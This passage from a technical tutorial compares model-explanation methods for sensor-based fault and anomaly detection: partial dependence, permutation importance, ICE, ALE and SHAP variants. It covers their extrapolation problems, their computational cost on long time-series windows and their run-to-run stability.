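In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley and Zhu (2016) demonstrated this with 200 points scattered closely around the line $x_2=x_1$ and an outcome of $x_1+x_2^2$. They fitted a tree with 100 leaves. Its partial dependence was much too high at low values of $x_1$, because the average included predictions from the empty corner where $x_1$ is low and $x_2$ is high. They then added noise to the outcome and trained 50 neural networks on fresh samples. The networks' cross-validated $R^2$ was between 0.965 and 0.975, about as high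 as the noise allowed, but many of their partial dependence curves were useless. A good test score doesn't rule out this problem, because the test data have the same correlations as the training data.

### Permutation and extrapolation

Permutation importance has the same weakness. It shuffles one sensor's readings among the stored rows and measures how much the prediction error grows:

$$VI_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[L\bigl(y_i,f(x^{(i)}_{\pi,j})\bigr)-L\bigl(y_i,f(x^{(i)})\bigr)\Bigr]$$

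Here $L$ is a loss such as the squared error, and $x^{(i)}_{\pi,j}$ is row $i$ with a shuffled reading for sensor $j$. Suppose the true outcomes in the example are 2, 4, 6 and 8, so the model makes no errors on the recorded rows. Reversing the order of sensor 1's readings changes the outputs to 100, 5, 5 and 100, which gives an importance of 4,517.5. If the model returned $x_1+x_2$ everywhere, the importance would be 5.

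Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, traced such errors to extrapolation. (The journal version, with Zhou, is *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*.) They simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten inputs, five of which had a weight of 1. Two of those five had a correlation of 0.9, and all the other inputs were independent. Random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three inputs with the same weight, and often above an input with a weight of 1.2. Linear models kept the correct order. Correlation therefore misleads only when the model is also flexible, and machine monitoring usually involves both.

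In a second simulation, the outcome depended on $x_1$ alone, but $x_2$ was correlated with it. Where there were data, the random forest's predictions depended almost entirely on $x_1$. In the corners without data, they depended on both inputs, because some trees used averages from one end of the data and some from the other. As a result, partial dependence showed an effect of $x_2$ that did not exist. The predictions of neural networks trained on repeated samples also varied most in these corners.

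To avoid extrapolation, one can draw the replacement values conditionally on the other sensors or retrain the model without the sensor. Both methods shrink the importance of redundant sensors, to zero if two sensors always agree. Hooker and Mentch suggest also removing redundant pairs together and retraining.

Researchers disagree about whether this shrinkage is an error. For a linear model whose two inputs have unit variance and correlation $\rho$, the conditional importance of an input with coefficient $\beta$ is $\beta^2(1-\rho^2)$, so a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 19% of its value at zero correlation. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, consider this underestimation as serious a problem as extrapolation. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, treat the reduced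 value as correct when they repeat the ten-input simulation. The reduced value suits an engineer deciding whether the plant can do without a gauge, but it is misleading for checking whether the model uses that gauge.

How much extrapolation distorts the results also depends on the model. On housing data, Borgonovo and colleagues found that the importance of one input in a linear regression with interaction terms fell from about 220 to 0.72 when they restricted the shuffling. The values for a random forest changed much less. They also plotted the distribution of the model's predictions before and after shuffling, where a long new tail is a sign of extrapolation. The same comparison works for the predictions that are averaged to make a partial dependence plot.

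### One curve per row

Individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots leave out the averaging and draw a separate curve for each stored row:

$$ICE_{i,j}(a)=f\bigl(a,x^{(i)}_{-j}\bigr)$$

The first four rows of the table are ICE curves, and partial dependence is their average. Curves with different shapes show that the sensor's effect depends on the other readings.

ICE uses the same queries as partial dependence, so it extrapolates just as far, but the engineer can mark where each curve does so. Hooker and Mentch draw a curve as a solid line only where the sensor's value is plausible given the row's other readings. In the example, every solid part rises by 1 per step, which is the correct effect. Hooker and Mentch found that the solid parts followed the true relationship reasonably well in simulations, where they knew the distribution of the data. A plant engineer doesn't know it and has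 to estimate the plausible range, perhaps from the most similar recorded rows.

Hooker and Mentch warn that averaging only the solid parts can attribute one input's effect to another. In the example, this gives averages of 2.5, 4, 6 and 7.5. The curve rises by 1.5 to 2 per step instead of 1, because moving to the right also replaces rows where sensor 2 is low with rows where it is high.

Analysts often centre ICE curves by subtracting each curve's value at a reference reading, which makes differences in shape easier to see. Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis*, give the sensor's minimum or maximum as the most common references. When sensors are correlated, either value can be unrealistic given the other readings in many rows. At the minimum, two of the four curves in the table start at 100, so centring shifts their values at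 realistic readings below −90. Each row's own recorded reading is a safer reference.

### M plots mix the sensors' effects

A marginal plot, or M plot, averages the model's output over rows in which the sensor actually has roughly the value in question:

$$M_j(a)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(X)\mid X_j=a\bigr]\approx\frac{1}{|N(a)|}\sum_{i\in N(a)}f\bigl(a,x^{(i)}_{-j}\bigr)$$

$N(a)$ is the set of rows whose reading of sensor $j$ is close to $a$. In the example, each value of sensor 1 has one matching row, so the M plot has the values 2, 4, 6, 8. It avoids the values of 100, but it rises by 2 per step although sensor 1 contributes only 1. The other 1 comes from sensor 2, which rises at the same time.

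The M plot for sensor 2 is identical, and it would stay the same if the model were $2x_1$ and ignored sensor 2. The M plot is the plotting equivalent of conditional SHAP, which can also credit an unused sensor. It describes well what the model tends to output when a gauge reads 3, but it can't show which gauge is responsible.

### Accumulated local effects

Apley and Zhu proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid both problems. The method averages small changes in the output instead of the output itself:

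1. Divide the sensor's range into $K$ intervals with edges $z_0,z_1,\dots,z_K$.
2. For every row in an interval, move the sensor to the upper edge and then to the lower edge, keep the other readings, and subtract the second output from the first.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, then shift the whole curve so that its mean over the data is zero.

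As a formula,

$$ALE_j(a)=\sum_{k=1}^{k(a)}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,x^{(i)}_j\in(z_{k-1},z_k]}\Bigl[f\bigl(z_k,x^{(i)}_{-j}\bigr)-f\bigl(z_{k-1},x^{(i)}_{-j}\bigr)\Bigr]-c$$

where $k(a)$ is the interval that contains $a$, $n_k$ is the number of rows in interval $k$, and $c$ is the centring constant.

With edges at 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first interval contains the rows (1,1) and (2,2). Moving sensor 1 from 1 to 2 changes the output from 2 to 3 in the first row and from 3 to 4 in the second, so the average change is 1. In the next interval, the row (3,3) gives $f(3,3)-f(2,3)=6-5=1$, and in the last, (4,4) gives $8-7=1$. The curve rises by 1 per step, from −1.5 to 1.5 after centring.

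Both predictions in each difference use the same reading for sensor 2, so its own contribution cancels. If a model is a sum of functions, one for each input, ALE therefore recovers each function, apart from a constant.

In Apley and Zhu's simulations with the tree and the neural networks, ALE stayed close to the true curves. They also compared the methods on real bicycle rental data from Washington, using a neural network with several correlated weather inputs. The partial dependence curve for rentals kept rising as the "feels like" temperature passed 40°C, while the ALE curve peaked at about 26°C and then fell. The true curve is unknown, but the ALE curve is more plausible.

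Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) measured the errors in a simulation in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*. They trained boosted trees on 1,250 rows in which two inputs had a correlation of 0.9. With a well-tuned model and curves computed on the training rows, the mean squared error for the first input was 0.28 for partial dependence and 0.016 for ALE. They measured each method's error against the curve that the same method gives for the true function.

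ALE needs more data, however. When Heiß and colleagues deliberately overfitted the trees and computed the curves on only 250 held-out rows, ALE's error for the second input was 0.60, compared with 0.39 for partial dependence. They conclude that computing the curves on the training rows is usually safe, and that the larger sample matters more than any bias from reusing those rows. Averaging curves from cross-validation helped most with overfitted models.

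### Moving one reading in a window

In a sensor window, each reading is also strongly correlated with the ones before and after it. If a tank stays at 600 mm for the whole window and the plot changes only the middle reading to 700 mm, the model receives a one-second spike of 100 mm, which no working level sensor records.

Consider a detector that looks for such spikes, with the score

$$f=(x_{t-1}-2x_t+x_{t+1})^2$$

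A steady level scores zero at any height. But the partial dependence at $x_t = a$ is $4(a-\mu)^2+4\sigma^2$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the average of the two neighbouring readings. The plot is a parabola with its lowest point at the mean level, so a nearly full or nearly empty tank appears to raise the score, although the level has no effect.

ALE is much better here. The two edges of an interval are on average about equally far from the neighbouring readings, so the changes cancel and the curve is nearly flat. ALE's queries still contain small spikes, however. If the level ranges from 500 to 800 mm, 100 equal intervals are each 3 mm wide, while the level in a tank filling at 0.3 mm a second changes by only a tenth of that width between readings. A neural network sensitive to spikes may respond to these too.

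For questions about level, it makes more sense to move the sensor's whole trajectory. Let $\mathbf x_j$ stand for all of sensor $j$'s readings in the window, and add the same amount $\delta$ to each:

$$T_j(\delta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}f\bigl(\mathbf x^{(i)}_j+\delta,\;\mathbf x^{(i)}_{-j}\bigr)$$

This preserves every change from one reading to the next, so the curve for the spike detector is exactly flat. Adding a ramp that grows from zero to $\delta$ instead shows the effect of a faster rise, and multiplying a vibration signal by a constant shows the effect of stronger vibration.

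A shifted trajectory can still contradict the other sensors, or put the level of a nearly full tank above its overflow. Small shifts limit these problems, and redundant gauges should be shifted together. In the two-sensor example, shifting both by 1 raises the output by 2, which is the effect of the quantity they both measure. There is no standard procedure for choosing these shifts, and *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) still lists explaining dynamical systems as an open challenge in engineering.

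### Averages that cancel

Suppose a rise in one pressure increases the predicted wear at sea level and reduces it by the same amount at altitude. If the stored rows are split evenly between the two regimes, the partial dependence curve is flat, and the engineer may dismiss a sensor that affects the prediction on every flight. ICE curves show the opposing effects, since half of them slope up and half slope down.

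ALE can also hide interactions between inputs. Apley and Zhu work through the model $f=x_1x_2$, where both inputs are standard normal with correlation $\rho$. Partial dependence on $x_1$ is zero everywhere, while ALE gives the parabola $\tfrac12\rho(x_1^2-1)$. This is because the local effect of $x_1$ is $x_2$, which averages $\rho x_1$ among rows near $x_1$, and ALE accumulates those averages. Neither curve shows that, at a fixed $x_1$, the effect reverses when $x_2$ changes sign. Apley and Zhu advise against interpreting either curve without a plot of both inputs together.

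When the regimes are known, the simplest remedy is to plot a separate curve for each, taking both the stored rows and the grid from that regime. For C-MAPSS subsets with six operating conditions, this means six curves per sensor. When the regimes are unknown, Heiß and colleagues point to REPID and GADGET, which search for regions where the individual curves are more alike. *RHALE* (2023), a variant of ALE, reports the standard deviation of the local effects along with their average. A flat curve with a large standard deviation may mean that opposite effects are cancelling out.

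Averaging over the prediction horizon can also hide reversals. Some failure models predict the probability of surviving beyond each future time rather than a single remaining life. Langbein and colleagues simulated 3,000 patients with a treatment that helped at first and harmed later. ICE curves drawn over time for a random survival forest showed the reversal, which an average over the five years would have blurred. For a machine, separate curves for 10, 50 and 100 cycles ahead serve the same purpose. The R package *survex* (Spytek, Krzyziński and colleagues, 2023) offers both partial dependence and ALE for such models. According to its documentation, partial dependence and ICE should be used with caution when variables are strongly correlated.

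### Where ALE fails

**The intervals can be too wide or too narrow.** Merging the last two intervals of the example into one from 2 to 4 brings back the extrapolation. The row (3,3) still gives a sensible change of 2, but (4,4) gives $f(4,4)-f(2,4)=8-100=-92$. The average is −45, so the curve falls by 45 where it should rise by 2. *DALE* (2022) reports a similar loss of accuracy on bicycle data, where ALE's normalised error grew from 0.04 to 0.83 as the number of intervals fell. DALE instead takes derivatives at the recorded rows, so wide intervals don't create unrealistic inputs. This works for neural networks but not for random forests, whose outputs change in jumps.

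Narrow intervals contain few rows, which makes the averages noisy. Heiß and colleagues show that when $n$ rows are split equally among $K$ intervals, the part of ALE's variance that comes from averaging within intervals grows roughly as $K/n$. They assume independent rows, so this variance is higher than the formula predicts when sensor windows overlap. *RHALE* sets the interval widths automatically and uses wide intervals only where the local effects are nearly constant, though its default settings may need adjusting for very small datasets.

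**A gap in the data can shift the whole ALE curve to its right.** Apley and Zhu place the interval edges at quantiles, so each interval holds about the same number of rows. If a pressure sensor has one cluster of readings at altitude and another at sea level, one interval may stretch across the gap. For that interval, ALE queries the model with a sea-level pressure and altitude readings from the other sensors. Because ALE adds up the intervals, an error there shifts the whole sea-level part of the curve. Equal-width intervals instead leave some intervals in the gap empty, with no differences to average. Plotting a separate curve for each regime avoids both problems.

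**ALE is still ambiguous for strongly correlated sensors.** Like marginal SHAP, it depends on which of several equivalent formulas the model has learned. It gives sensor 1 a slope of 1 for $x_1+x_2$ but 10 for $10x_1-8x_2$, although the two models agree on every recorded row. ALE also worked in the example only because the model gave sensible predictions when the sensors differed by 1. If the model had returned 100 whenever they differed, the last step of the curve would have been $8-100=-92$. When several gauges measure the same thing, one curve for the group is more trustworthy than a separate curve for each gauge.

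### Why the curve is not a control setting

The ALE curve adds up small changes in the model's output calculated under different conditions, and each change applies only near the rows that produced it. The curve rises by 3 between readings of 1 and 4, but raising sensor 1 from 1 to 4 while sensor 2 stays at 1 does not add 3 to the output. The model returns 100 for that combination. Apley and Zhu say it is wrong to read an ALE plot as the effect of changing one sensor while the others stay fixed, even for a perfectly additive model.

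The curve also does not predict what happens if someone changes a setting on the machine. In Zhu and Apley's example, a model that predicts scurvy from citrus consumption alone would suggest that citrus juice prevents the disease, but boiled juice did not, because boiling degrades the vitamin C. Control loops cause the same problem in a plant. If a controller opens a cooling valve whenever a bearing runs hot, a failure model may learn that a wide-open valve precedes failures, and its ALE curve will correctly rise with the valve position. An operator who closed the valve to lower the predicted risk would make the bearing hotter.

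## What the computation costs on long series

LIME, SHAP and partial dependence all pass altered windows through the model, so the number of model evaluations gives a first estimate of how much computation they need. With Kernel SHAP's default settings, attributing one SWaT alarm to individual sensor readings can take more than 700,000 evaluations, and the plant produces a new window every second.

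### Counting model evaluations

An exact Shapley calculation requires the value of all $2^M$ coalitions of $M$ players. With marginal replacement, each value is an average over $K$ background examples, so the calculation takes $2^M K$ model evaluations. Each additional player doubles that number.

Kernel SHAP evaluates only a sample of the coalitions and fits a regression to them. The SHAP library samples $2M+2{,}048$ coalitions by default, according to its documentation. RAPIDS, a collection of data-science libraries for graphics processors, uses the same default in its own version of Kernel SHAP. Each coalition again needs $K$ evaluations.

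Permutation sampling adds the players one at a time in random order and records how much each one changes the output. The SHAP library goes through each order forwards and then backwards, which takes $2(M+1)$ coalition values, and its `shap_values` function uses ten orders by default. The library can skip an evaluation when a background value equals the current one, which reduces computation for valves that rarely move.

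LIME has no background multiplier, because each altered copy of the window receives only one set of replacement values. By default it runs 5,000 evaluations for any number of players, so its estimates become less precise as windows get longer.

A partial dependence curve takes one model evaluation for each combination of grid value and stored row. Accumulated local effects need only two evaluations per row, regardless of the number of intervals. Both methods describe the model as a whole, so an engineer computes them once per model, not once per alarm.

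The table assumes 100 background examples for SHAP, and 20 grid values and 1,000 stored windows for the curves.

| Method | Evaluations | 2,550 readings as players | 51 sensors as players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | $2^M K$ | about $4\times10^{769}$ | about $2\times10^{17}$ |
| Kernel SHAP, default | $(2M+2{,}048)K$ | 714,800 | 215,000 |
| Permutation sampling, ten orders | $20(M+1)K$ | 5,102,000 | 104,000 |
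| LIME, default | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Partial dependence, all curves | $20\times1{,}000\times M$ | 51,000,000 | 1,020,000 |
| Accumulated local effects, all curves | $2\times1{,}000\times M$ | 5,100,000 | 102,000 |

To explain every window of a stream sampled once a second, Kernel SHAP would need a model that processes an altered window in 1.4 microseconds, because each explanation requires 714,800 of them. Building them all at once would also take 14.6 GB of memory at eight bytes per reading.

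Grouping the readings by sensor cuts Kernel SHAP's evaluations by only 70%, because the default budget includes a constant 2,048 coalitions, which make up most of the smaller total. Precision improves much more, since the default provides 42 coalitions per player for 51 sensors, compared with 2.8 for 2,550 readings. Reaching 42 per player without grouping would take 10.75 million evaluations, fifty times as many as with grouping.

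Sampling is unnecessary when there are very few players. Eleven players form 2,048 coalitions, fewer than Kernel SHAP's default budget. The R packages *permshap* and *kernelshap* return exact values, relative to the chosen background set, for up to eight players. SWaT's six treatment stages need 64 coalitions, or 6,400 evaluations. ShaTS normally samples coalitions, but it never draws more coalitions of a given size than exist. With the budget Franco de la Peña and colleagues chose for the six stages, it covers every coalition, so those attributions are exact too.

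Since version 0.47.0, Kernel SHAP in the SHAP library by default keeps only the ten most important players and gives the rest zero. On a flattened window, a sensor's total then includes at most ten of its 50 readings. To get values for all 51 sensors, an analyst has to set `l1_reg` to `num_features(51)`. Franco de la Peña and colleagues used version 0.46.0, so anyone who repeats their comparison with a newer version should check this setting first.

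### Measured times

Mishra and colleagues timed several methods on 50-step SWaT windows, using an Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics card. Kernel SHAP took 18.7 seconds per window, ShaTS took 21.8, and their own retrieval method took 22.0 with either of its two ways of compressing the windows. On data from a distributed computing system with ten channels, each method took less than half a second. At 18.7 seconds per window, explaining every SWaT window from one day would take almost 19 days.

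Model evaluations alone don't account for the retrieval method's 22 seconds. Replacing each of 51 sensors with readings from three similar windows takes 153 evaluations, and doing the same for each individual reading takes 7,650. Searching 49,500 stored windows, each compressed to eight numbers, once per sensor takes about 20 million multiplications, which a graphics card can do in well under a second. The remaining time may come from compressing the altered windows or from overhead in the code, so a better implementation could be much faster.

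Franco de la Peña and colleagues found ShaTS faster than Kernel SHAP. They used an RTX 4080 with 16 GB of memory and ten-step windows with 69 inputs per step, and set a limit of one second per explanation. They tried 500 to 8,000 coalitions and 10 to 320 background examples. ShaTS met the limit in most of these settings. Kernel SHAP missed it more often and frequently ran out of graphics memory. It could not run with the largest settings, where the altered windows alone would fill 14 GB.

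A second test used a fixed budget of 2,000 coalitions and 40 background examples and varied the window from 2 to 60 steps. ShaTS took almost the same time at every length because it always had 44 players. Kernel SHAP soon passed one second as the window grew. Its results would also have been poor on the longest windows, where it had to estimate 4,140 attributions from 2,000 coalitions.

Window length therefore doesn't explain why ShaTS took less than a second in one study and 22 seconds in the other. The studies used different models and graphics cards, and Mishra and colleagues do not report how many coalitions or background examples they gave Kernel SHAP and ShaTS. Using more of either is the most likely reason for the slower time, but the published figures can't confirm it. In the ShaTS comparison itself, the accuracy tests used 500 background examples, more than any of the timing tests,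 so the timings don't cover the setting used to measure accuracy. An engineer should time the exact configuration that will run in the plant.

Kim and Park report that GroupSegment-SHAP was on average 3.38 times faster than TimeSHAP on the electrical transformer data. With the largest budget, GroupSegment-SHAP took 0.47 seconds per window and TimeSHAP took 2.0. On their other data, the speedup ranged from 1.6 times on movement recordings to 12 times on heart recordings with 1,000 time steps. But on the heart recordings, WindowSHAP was almost ten times faster than GroupSegment-SHAP, which has to search each window for places to cut.

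Kernel SHAP was faster than all of them, at 0.026 seconds on the transformer data, but it did worst in the deletion test on all four data sets. The comparison may be uneven. Kim and Park describe the budgets as matched, but in their complexity analysis GroupSegment-SHAP uses one evaluation per player for each unit of budget. With 24 players, a budget of 50 would then mean about 1,200 evaluations, against 50 sampled coalitions for Kernel SHAP.

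### Shortcuts and what they give up

**Tree SHAP** works from the structure of a tree model instead of querying it. A tree's output is a sum over its leaves, so the additivity axiom lets each leaf be treated as a separate small game. A leaf six splits down involves at most six readings, however long the window is. A recursive algorithm solves all these games in polynomial time, so the running time grows as a fixed power of the problem's size instead of doubling with each added input.

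This makes Tree SHAP the obvious choice for a random forest that predicts remaining life, but it does not work for neural networks. It also returns one value per column, so the analyst must sum each sensor's values instead of treating the sensor as one player. It is exact only for marginal replacement, as Marzouk and de la Higuera note in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* (2024).

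**Gradient-based variants** use backpropagation, the same method used to train neural networks. One backward pass gives the slope of the model's output with respect to each of the 2,550 readings. Integrated gradients, a common version, averages these slopes along a straight line from a reference window to the current one and multiplies each average by the change in that reading. A few dozen passes are often enough.

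Integrated gradients can differ from the Shapley value. Suppose the output is $x_1^2x_2$ and both inputs rise from 0 to 1. Raising either input alone leaves the output at 0, so the Shapley value gives each 1/2, while integrated gradients gives 2/3 to $x_1$ and 1/3 to $x_2$. Integrated gradients also needs access to the network's internals, and windows halfway between the reference and the alarm may be as unrealistic as SHAP's mixtures.

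**Learned explainers** move the computation to a training phase. Kernel SHAP solves a new regression for every window, but FastSHAP trains a second neural network on the same kind of regression problem across many windows. One pass through the trained network then returns all the attributions for a window. These attributions are approximate, and their error is hard to check, especially on alarms, which by definition look unlike most of the training windows. Engineers must also retrain the explainer whenever the monitoring model changes.

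**Merging old time steps**, as TimeSHAP does, takes little computation. In a 50-step window, testing every split between old and recent steps takes at most 100 coalition values. If the method keeps the ten most recent steps separate and merges the other 40, exact Shapley values for the resulting eleven players require only 2,048 coalitions. But if a slow drift begins in the merged part, the explanation cannot show when it began.

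A shorter window also reduces computation time. Mishra and colleagues tested a version of their method on SWaT that compresses windows with an autoencoder. Its top-3 recall, the share of attacked devices among the three highest attributions, was 0.592 with five-step windows, 0.537 with 50 steps and 0.287 with 500. A long window can therefore be both slower and less accurate for sudden attacks, though faults that develop over hours may still need one.

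**Explaining only alarms** saves the most computing time. A threshold at the 99.95th percentile of normal errors gives about 43 false alarms a day at one reading per second, and explaining them at 18.7 seconds each takes 13 minutes. But a real attack produces many alarms in a row. Explaining seven minutes of them with Kernel SHAP would take more than two hours, so it makes sense to explain the first few windows and then perhaps one in ten. The engineer loses the explanations of normal windows, which would show whether a sensor that ranks high during an alarm also ranks high during normal operation.

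The one-second limit doesn't apply everywhere. In the blast furnace that Mishra and colleagues studied, process cycles last several hours, so a 22-second wait is harmless. A jet engine that delivers one row of data per flight leaves even more time.

### When exact values are tractable

Complexity theory shows which models allow exact SHAP values on long windows and which probably never will. Since the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output, anyone who can compute them all can also compute that average. If a detector returns 1 for an alarm and 0 otherwise, and every on/off input pattern is equally likely, the average is the share of patterns that raise an alarm, so computing it means counting those patterns.

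Counting problems of this kind can be #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for #P-hard problems, and most researchers expect none exists. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that, when inputs are independent, computing SHAP values is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) uses the link to counting to show that computing SHAP values is #P-hard even for a binarized neural network with a single hidden layer.

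The difficulty also depends on how SHAP fills in absent players. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows that marginal SHAP takes polynomial time for linear models, decision trees and tree ensembles used for regression, even when the inputs are dependent. Conditional SHAP, which fills in absent players more realistically, takes polynomial time for these models if the inputs are independent, but is NP-hard to compute exactly when the distribution comes from a finite data set.

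SHAP values are hard to compute in both versions for tree ensembles that classify by majority vote, because a vote is not a sum of the trees' outputs. An engineer with a random forest can avoid this by explaining the average probability across the trees instead of the winning class. For recurrent networks, which process a window one step at a time, Marzouk and colleagues prove that the computation is hard even when the background set is a single reference window.

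Marzouk and de la Higuera found an exception for Markovian time series, in which each value depends only on the one before it. With these inputs, exact conditional SHAP takes polynomial time for decision trees and for weighted automata, which compute their output by multiplying one matrix for each symbol in a sequence. If a valve's position is missing at second 3 but known at seconds 2 and 4, the rest of the sequence adds no information about it. An algorithm can therefore average over missing values one step at a time instead of listing every possible sequence.

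This result is of limited use for a plant because it covers sequences of discrete symbols, so continuous readings have to be binned. With four bins for each of 51 channels, a single time step has about $5\times10^{30}$ possible states. Unmeasured conditions such as wear also influence later readings, which makes the readings a hidden Markov process, and computing conditional SHAP for such processes is again #P-hard. Some researchers approximate neural networks with weighted automata, but computing SHAP exactly for the automaton doesn't give exact values for the original detector.

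*Verified SHAP* (2026) gives provable bounds on a neural network's exact Shapley values instead of the values themselves. These bounds could be enough for maintenance, because if one sensor's lower bound lies above the upper bounds for all the others, that sensor certainly ranks first. The hardness results also do not rule out good approximations, since they concern exact values in the worst case.

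### What a limited budget buys

With permutation sampling, the error is easy to estimate. Let $s_i$ be the standard deviation of what player $i$ adds across random orders. After $R$ independent orders,

$$\text{standard error of }\hat\varphi_i=\frac{s_i}{\sqrt R},\qquad \text{evaluations}=R\,(M+1)\,K$$

Halving the error takes four times as many evaluations. In the toy model of bearing temperature and vibration, temperature added 3.5 or 4.5 to the score depending on the order, so $s_i$ is 0.5, and 100 orders give a standard error of 0.05. If the spread were the same, reaching that standard error with 100 background examples would take 520,000 evaluations for 51 sensors and 25.5 million for 2,550 readings. With more than eight players, the *permshap* package samples until the values are sufficiently precise and reports their standard errors.

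Going through each order in both directions can give much better estimates. In the toy model, the average of the two directions is exactly the Shapley value. The SHAP documentation explains that one order and its reverse are enough for an exact result in any model whose inputs interact at most two at a time. Whichever input of an interacting pair comes second receives the whole interaction, and reversing the order gives it to the other.

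Detectors based on principal component analysis, a standard tool in process monitoring, compress readings linearly, so their squared reconstruction error contains only products of two readings. One forward and backward pass over 51 sensors therefore gives exact marginal SHAP values. This takes 104 coalition values, or 10,400 evaluations with 100 background examples.

For their retrieval method, Mishra and colleagues measured accuracy directly, by varying how many similar windows supply the replacement values:

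| Retrieved windows per sensor | Evaluations for 51 sensors | Top-3 recall on SWaT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 0.472 |
| 2 | 102 | 0.513 |
| 3 | 153 | 0.537 |
| 5 | 255 | 0.537 |
| 10 | 510 | 0.550 |
| 50 | 2,550 | 0.550 |

Almost all the improvement comes from the first three windows. With 50 windows, a score for how early and how consistently the method found the attacked device fell from 0.503 to 0.461, perhaps because the additional windows are less similar to the current one.

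These budgets determine what can run on an edge device, a small computer installed next to the machine. On a device that evaluates 1,000 windows per second, Kernel SHAP with its defaults and 100 background examples would take 12 minutes for 2,550 readings and three and a half minutes for 51 sensors. Exact values for six treatment stages with ten background examples would take 0.64 seconds. The SHAP documentation also recommends reducing the background set for larger problems, either to a single reference or to cluster averages. According to SHAP's *Permutation explainer* notebook, masking clustered inputs together also makes the calculation much faster.

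Sengupta, Khadka and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio*, propose avoiding altered inputs altogether on such devices. Their score needs one pass over recorded readings and outputs, which is very cheap, but it ranks sensors for the whole recording and cannot explain a particular alarm. The published definition also has a more basic problem. With $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ as the means of a sensor's readings and the model's outputs, it simplifies to

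$$\frac{(\bar x-\bar y)^2/2}{\operatorname{Var}(x)+\operatorname{Var}(y)+(\bar x-\bar y)^2/2}$$

This formula does not measure whether the sensor and the output vary together. Shuffling the sensor's readings does not change the score, and if the readings and outputs all average zero, every sensor scores zero.

For most plants, it is simpler to run the detector on the edge device and send only the alarm windows to a server for explanation. A window of 2,550 readings takes about 10 kB, so even a slow connection is enough.

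## Repeating the explanation to see whether it holds

If SHAP attributes an alarm to a pressure sensor in one run and to a flow meter in the next, neither result is a good reason to send a technician. Repeating an explanation is the simplest way to find such problems, but what a change means depends on what varied between the runs.

### Five sources of change

| What varies | What stays the same | What a large change suggests |
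|---|---|---|
| Random samples inside the explainer | Window, model, background set | Too few samples |
| Draw of the background set | Window, model, number of examples | A background set that is too small or mixes regimes |
| Training seed | Window, training data, type of model, method | Models that predict about equally well but use different sensors |
| Window position, by one step | Model, method | Badly placed segments, or a model that reacts sharply to small changes |
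| Explanation method | Window, model | Methods that measure different quantities |

Attributions for the same model and window should stay the same, so changes caused by random sampling or the background draw are flaws in the explanation. Retraining produces a different model, which may rely on other sensors, so the explanations from before and after retraining can both be correct.

Shifting the window by one step can reveal either kind of problem. Suppose a window of 50 readings is divided into five segments of ten, each treated as a player, and a pressure spike is the 41st reading. The spike is in the fifth segment, but one step later it is the 40th reading and falls in the fourth. Its attribution moves to another segment although nothing has happened in the plant. Treating each sensor as one player avoids this. But the explanation should change if an old disturbance has just dropped out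 of the window. When a detector predicts every channel, the channel with the largest error may also change between steps, so the engineer should keep explaining the same channel during the test.

### Measuring agreement

Two runs might give these attributions for one alarm:

| Sensor | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tank level | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Pressure | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Flow | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Temperature | 1.0 | 1.0 |
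| Valve position | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares the two orders. With $n$ sensors and a difference of $d_i$ between sensor $i$'s two ranks, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times2}{5\times24}=0.9$$

The Jaccard index compares only the top $k$ sensors, dividing the number that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. The top two are level and pressure in one run and level and flow in the other, so the index is 1/3. For the top three, it is 1. A technician with time to check two instruments would notice the difference, although the attributions barely changed.

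The two measures can also rank models differently. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), Balfaqih and Arief trained models on 20 random splits of shipping records with 47 inputs. Logistic regression had the highest average rank correlation between runs, at 0.92, while the two tree-based models scored 0.76 to 0.79. But the tree-based models had the most stable top five inputs, with Jaccard values of 0.76 and 0.80. Most of the 47 inputs had little effect on these models, and their order at the bottom of the list was mostly noise. For maintenance, the top of the list is more important.

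Overlap also depends on how many items are ranked. Two random top-three lists share 1.5 items on average if they are drawn from six treatment stages, but only 0.18 if they are drawn from 51 sensors.

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) defines two indices for repeated LIME explanations, which it treats as stable when they are statistically equal. The Variable Stability Index (VSI) is the average share of selected inputs that two runs have in common. If three runs select level and pressure, level and flow, and level and pressure again, the three pairs of runs share 1/2, 1 and 1/2 of their inputs, so the VSI is 0.67. The Coefficient Stability Index (CSI) measures how often the confidence intervals for an input's coefficient overlap between runs. If the intervals for level are 4.0–5.0, 4.6–5.6 and 5.2–6.2, two of the three pairs overlap, so level scores 0.67. The CSI is the average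 of these scores over the inputs. Very wide intervals nearly always overlap, so poorly estimated coefficients can also produce a high CSI.

Sensitivity measures how much an attribution changes when the input changes slightly. If raising a reading by 0.05 standard deviations raises its attribution from 4.0 to 4.4, the sensitivity is $0.4/0.05=8$. This is not necessarily a fault, because for the model $f=8x$, marginal SHAP gives $8(x-\mu)$, which also has a sensitivity of 8. A large change in attribution is more suspicious when the model's output stays the same. For time series, *Introducing the Attribution Stability Indicator* (Schlegel and Keim, 2023) proposes a measure that also accounts for how closely the altered series correlates with the original.

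### How much SHAP changes between runs

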